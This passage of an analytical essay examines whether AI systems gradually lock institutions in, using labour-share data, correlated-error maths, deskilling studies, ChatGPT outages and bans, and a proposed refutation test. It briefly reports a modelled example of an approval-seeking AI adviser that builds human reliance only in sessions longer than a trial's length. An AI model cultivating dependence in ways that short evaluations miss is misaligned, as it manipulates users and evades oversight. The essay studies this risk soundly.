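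GDP and gross domestic income measure the same economy, one by its output and the other by what people and businesses earn from it, so the difference between them hardly matters here. The treatment of self-employed people matters much more. The 49.6 per cent figure covers only employees' pay and benefits. The 60 per cent figure comes from the Penn World Table, an international dataset that also counts part of self-employed people's earnings as payment for their work. That series starts at about 63 per cent in 1950 and ends in 2023, according to FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* (2026), so it cannot confirm the claim about a full century and misses the latest fall.

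DiSalvo and York report in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* that employees received 50.4 per cent of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026, and the owners of unincorporated businesses another 6.7 per cent. If all the owners' income counted as pay, labour's share would be 57.1 per cent. On this rough estimate, differences in definition can explain up to about seven of the ten percentage points, and most of the rest is probably a real decline.

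A third official figure lies between the other two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* covers nonfarm businesses and excludes government. The Bureau assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees and treats the rest of their income as a return on capital. DiSalvo and York estimate that this method assigned less than a fifth of self-employment income to capital in 1990 and about half today, which accounts for some of the fall in the labor share.

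DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower business taxes, prefer to leave out taxes and depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Labour then receives 68.3 per cent of what remains, compared with about 69 per cent in the late 1940s and 75 per cent in the 1970s. They have a good point about taxes, because a new tariff lowers labour's share of gross income even though no business owner receives the money.

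Leaving out depreciation is riskier when the question is how much the economy depends on human labour. Suppose a company earns $100 million, of which $60 million goes on wages, $10 million on replacing equipment and $30 million on profit. After it automates, its income is the same, but wages fall to $50 million, replacing computers costs $25 million and profit is $25 million. Labour's share of gross income falls from 60 to 50 per cent, while its share of income net of depreciation stays at two-thirds.

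None of these figures shows that AI is the cause. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026) finds that the recent fall resembles earlier ones in how it follows the business cycle and in how much of it comes from activity shifting between parts of the economy. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says that the productivity gains so far predate AI. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to business owners who report pay as profit for tax reasons, according to econjared's account of their research in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*.

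The record low is therefore weak evidence for link 2. A fall concentrated in the industries that use AI most would be much stronger evidence if it remained after these corrections.

### How many independent opinions there are

Correlated errors are easier to interpret, because a simple formula converts them into a number of independent opinions. Suppose n institutions judge the same cases, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging their judgements is then as good as averaging the judgements of

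n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent institutions. The formula comes from comparing variances. If each institution's error has a variance of v, the average of n independent errors has a variance of v ÷ n. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1) × r, because shared errors do not cancel out.

With no correlation, 20 institutions count as 20 independent ones. Even a modest correlation reduces that number sharply. At r = 0.1 they count as 20 ÷ 2.9, or 6.9, and at r = 0.5 as 20 ÷ 10.5, or 1.9. At r = 0.65, the rough figure for models rating CVs, 20 systems would count as only 1.5.

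If the correlation between the systems' errors is r = 0.5, adding another 20 systems of the same kind would raise the effective number of independent judgements only from 1.90 to 1.95, and no number of them could raise it above 2. Adding one caseworker who is as accurate as each system, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would raise it from 1.9 to 2.9 if the city gave the caseworker's judgement enough weight.

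The right comparison is with the people the software replaced, who were never fully independent either. If 20 caseworkers learned from the same manual and their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they were equivalent to 3.0 independent opinions. Replacing them with 20 systems whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would reduce that number to 1.9, a much smaller loss than a fall from 20. The formula also doesn't detect an error that is the same in every case. If every office overestimates every claimant's income by $50, the correlation between their errors could still be zero.

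Calculating r requires knowing the correct answers. A dozen cities could each score the same 500 past claims that independent auditors have already checked by hand. This would be cheap, but vendors would have to let the cities share the results.

### Overrides and appeals

A caseworker who never overrules an AI system's scores might be careless, or the scores might always be right. The number of overrides is therefore hard to interpret unless someone knows which scores are wrong. Testers can plant a few wrong scores among ordinary claims, count how many the staff catch, and correct the rest before any claimant loses money.

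Appeal counts are similarly ambiguous. If successful appeals fall from 1,000 a year to 200, the office may be making fewer mistakes, or people may have given up appealing. Sahoo adds that a formal right to challenge decisions can make a system look fair even if challenges almost never succeed. Auditors can check whether mistakes have fallen by reviewing a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

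These checks have to continue after the purchase. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person whose reliance on an AI adviser changes with use:

next reliance = (1 − d) × reliance + g × (1 − reliance)

Reliance is the share of decisions in which the person follows the AI system's advice. The advice builds reliance at a strength g, and reliance fades at a rate d. If g is 0.2 and d is 0.05 a month, a caseworker who starts by deferring to the system on 10 per cent of claims will defer on 28 per cent after one month, 41 per cent after two and eventually about 80 per cent. Oberman proves that a limit on influence checked only when the system is first deployed does not usefully limit what the person may later lose.

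The length of a trial can change how an AI adviser behaves. In one of Oberman's examples, an AI system that seeks approval never tries to build reliance in sessions of 15 exchanges, but does in sessions of 16. The threshold depends on the example's assumptions, but a two-week trial could miss a problem that appears in the second year.

### Taking the system away

A reversal test of the benefits office would begin with a record of how well caseworkers judged claims before the office adopted the scorer. Every year, a random group of caseworkers would spend three months judging a sample of claims without seeing the scores. The office could keep using its normal process to decide payments, so the test would not put anyone's income at risk.

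The caseworkers' accuracy on their first day without the scorer would matter least. If it fell to 80 per cent, from 90 per cent before the scorer was introduced, they might only be out of practice. If it returned to 89 per cent within three months, the skill would have survived. If it was still 81 per cent by then, the office would have lost something that practice alone could not quickly restore.

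The test covers variety and choice as well as skill. Variety has returned if caseworkers in different cities begin to disagree again about difficult claims, and for different reasons. The council has regained its choice if it could in practice adopt another method, even if it then decides to keep the scorer. Whether it could depends on contracts, budgets and the law as well as on staff.

In Oberman's model, reliance is reversible because it fades once the adviser stops encouraging it. At the rate used above, it would halve in about 14 months. This may be optimistic, because the model assumes the person's own ability stays intact in the meantime, which Oberman acknowledges as a limitation.

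*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) gives reason for caution about that assumption. It studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The patients were not randomly assigned, so differences between them could explain some of the fall. The study also did not follow the doctors through a long period without AI, so it cannot show whether their skill would have come back.

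The effect on people's skills seems to depend on how they use the system. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Pupils who had used an ordinary chatbot then did 17 per cent worse in an exam without it than pupils who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. However, these pupils were still learning, whereas an experienced caseworker already has the skills that might be lost.

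### Outages, bans and forced changes

When an accident or a government takes an AI system away, researchers can compare what happens with a time or place where people still had it. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao (2024) did this in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, which the Financial Stability Board cites as an early example of a useful method, and found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages. This is good evidence that some investors were relying on ChatGPT at the time, which surveys can easily miss. But it doesn't show that they had lost the ability to work without it, because outages last hours and investors may have just waited for the service to return.

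Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted about four weeks in the spring of 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. But the use of tools that evade internet blocks rose, and many Italians seem to have got around the ban, so the recovery may not mean that programmers had relearned how to work without ChatGPT.

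Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used data on more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, with more mixed results. Less experienced Italians produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release, when few people could have lost a skill through disuse, so a similar ban in 2026 would be a much better test.

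Forced changes of supplier last longer and affect whole organisations, but the work may pass to another AI system, as it did at the Pentagon. An office that changes supplier should therefore have its caseworkers judge a sample of claims unaided before the new software arrives, since it may not get another opportunity for years.

### Slower recovery as a warning

Ecologists have looked for signs that a lake or forest is close to a sudden change. Marten Scheffer and colleagues explain in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that as many systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small shocks, and their ordinary fluctuations become larger and last longer.

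A benefits office could look for the same signs in its backlog. Suppose a fraction a of any excess backlog remains after each week. If a is 0.5, the office clears half of the extra claims from a public holiday in one week. If a rises to 0.9, clearing half takes nearly seven weeks. With random weekly shocks of the same size, the backlog's variance would also be about four times as large, because more of each shock would remain when the next one arrived.

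The warning signs work in some ecosystems. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to a lake and detected warning signs more than a year before its food web had finished changing. However, *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, 2012) shows that researchers who study only systems that collapsed can mistake chance patterns for warnings. The method also needs long, regular records and a system that changes slowly, but a vendor may update its model every few months.

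The idea is also hard to apply to lock-in because slower recovery warns that an arrangement is about to change, while a locked-in arrangement survives attempts to change it. If the scorer breaks down and the office restores it the next morning without discussion, that quick recovery may be a sign of entrenchment. The office therefore needs to track separately how quickly services to claimants recover after each shock and how quickly it returns to the same software. It should worry if services take longer to recover but it returns to the software as quickly as before.

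Slower service alone only justifies further investigation, because budget cuts, a recession or an influx of claimants could cause it without any AI. Comparing how offices recover from the same shock would help separate these causes. For example, after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in July 2024, Delta took several days longer than other large US airlines to restore its flights. Such comparisons can identify which organizations had enough slack, even if they cannot predict a tipping point.

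### Democratic accountability

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that 74 per cent of people now live in autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005. Over the same period, the number of countries moving towards autocracy rose from 12 to 44, while the number moving towards democracy fell from 27 to 18.

These trends are consistent with the fear that people are losing influence over their governments, but they began too early for today's AI to have started them. The average level of democracy peaked in 2012 across countries, and in 2003 when countries are weighted by population. AI could still be making the decline harder to reverse, so whether countries recover is more relevant to link 5 than the total number of autocracies.

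Nord and colleagues call a recovery that soon follows a decline a "U-turn". Ten of the 18 countries moving towards democracy are making U-turns, including all three that joined the list in 2025. Governments can therefore still change course, though Nord and colleagues cite Zambia to show how fragile such recoveries can be. The claim would gain support if U-turns became rarer in countries whose police and public offices relied heavily on AI, but not in otherwise similar countries. Nobody has yet tested this by combining the V-Dem ratings with good data on governments' use of AI.

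### A result that would refute the claim

If evidence of a slow harm doesn't appear, people who believe in it can always say that it needs more time. To prevent this, researchers would have to choose the institutions, the measures and the deadline before they knew the results. They could, for example, register 200 public offices that buy AI systems in 2027 for important decisions, find similar offices that do not, and follow both groups until the end of 2032, including any office that stops using its system.

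For offices of this kind, the claim of gradual lock-in would be wrong if AI use kept growing and all of the following were true:

- **Skill returns:** In at least nine out of ten reversal tests, staff regain their earlier accuracy and speed within six months.
- **Variety survives:** Errors are no more correlated between offices with AI than between offices without it.
- **Correction stays quick:** Offices with AI take no longer to get from the first documented warning to a remedy.
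- **Exit remains a real choice:** When an audit finds that a system does more harm than leaving it would cost, offices abandon it at least as often as the comparison offices abandon other failing arrangements.

The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, and eight out of ten or a full year might also be reasonable. It matters more that both sides agree on them in 2027. The opposite result on all four, especially if it worsened with each year of use, would be strong evidence of entrenchment, but no five-year study could establish that the entrenchment is permanent.

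Mixed results would show which link in the argument fails. If errors became more correlated but offices still corrected them quickly, link 3 would hold and link 4 would fail, so AI would be making institutions more alike without locking them in. If skills disappeared but councils readily paid to rebuild them, link 5 would fail. A rise in labour's share of income would not refute the claim, because a well-paid workforce can still depend on software that nobody knows how to replace.
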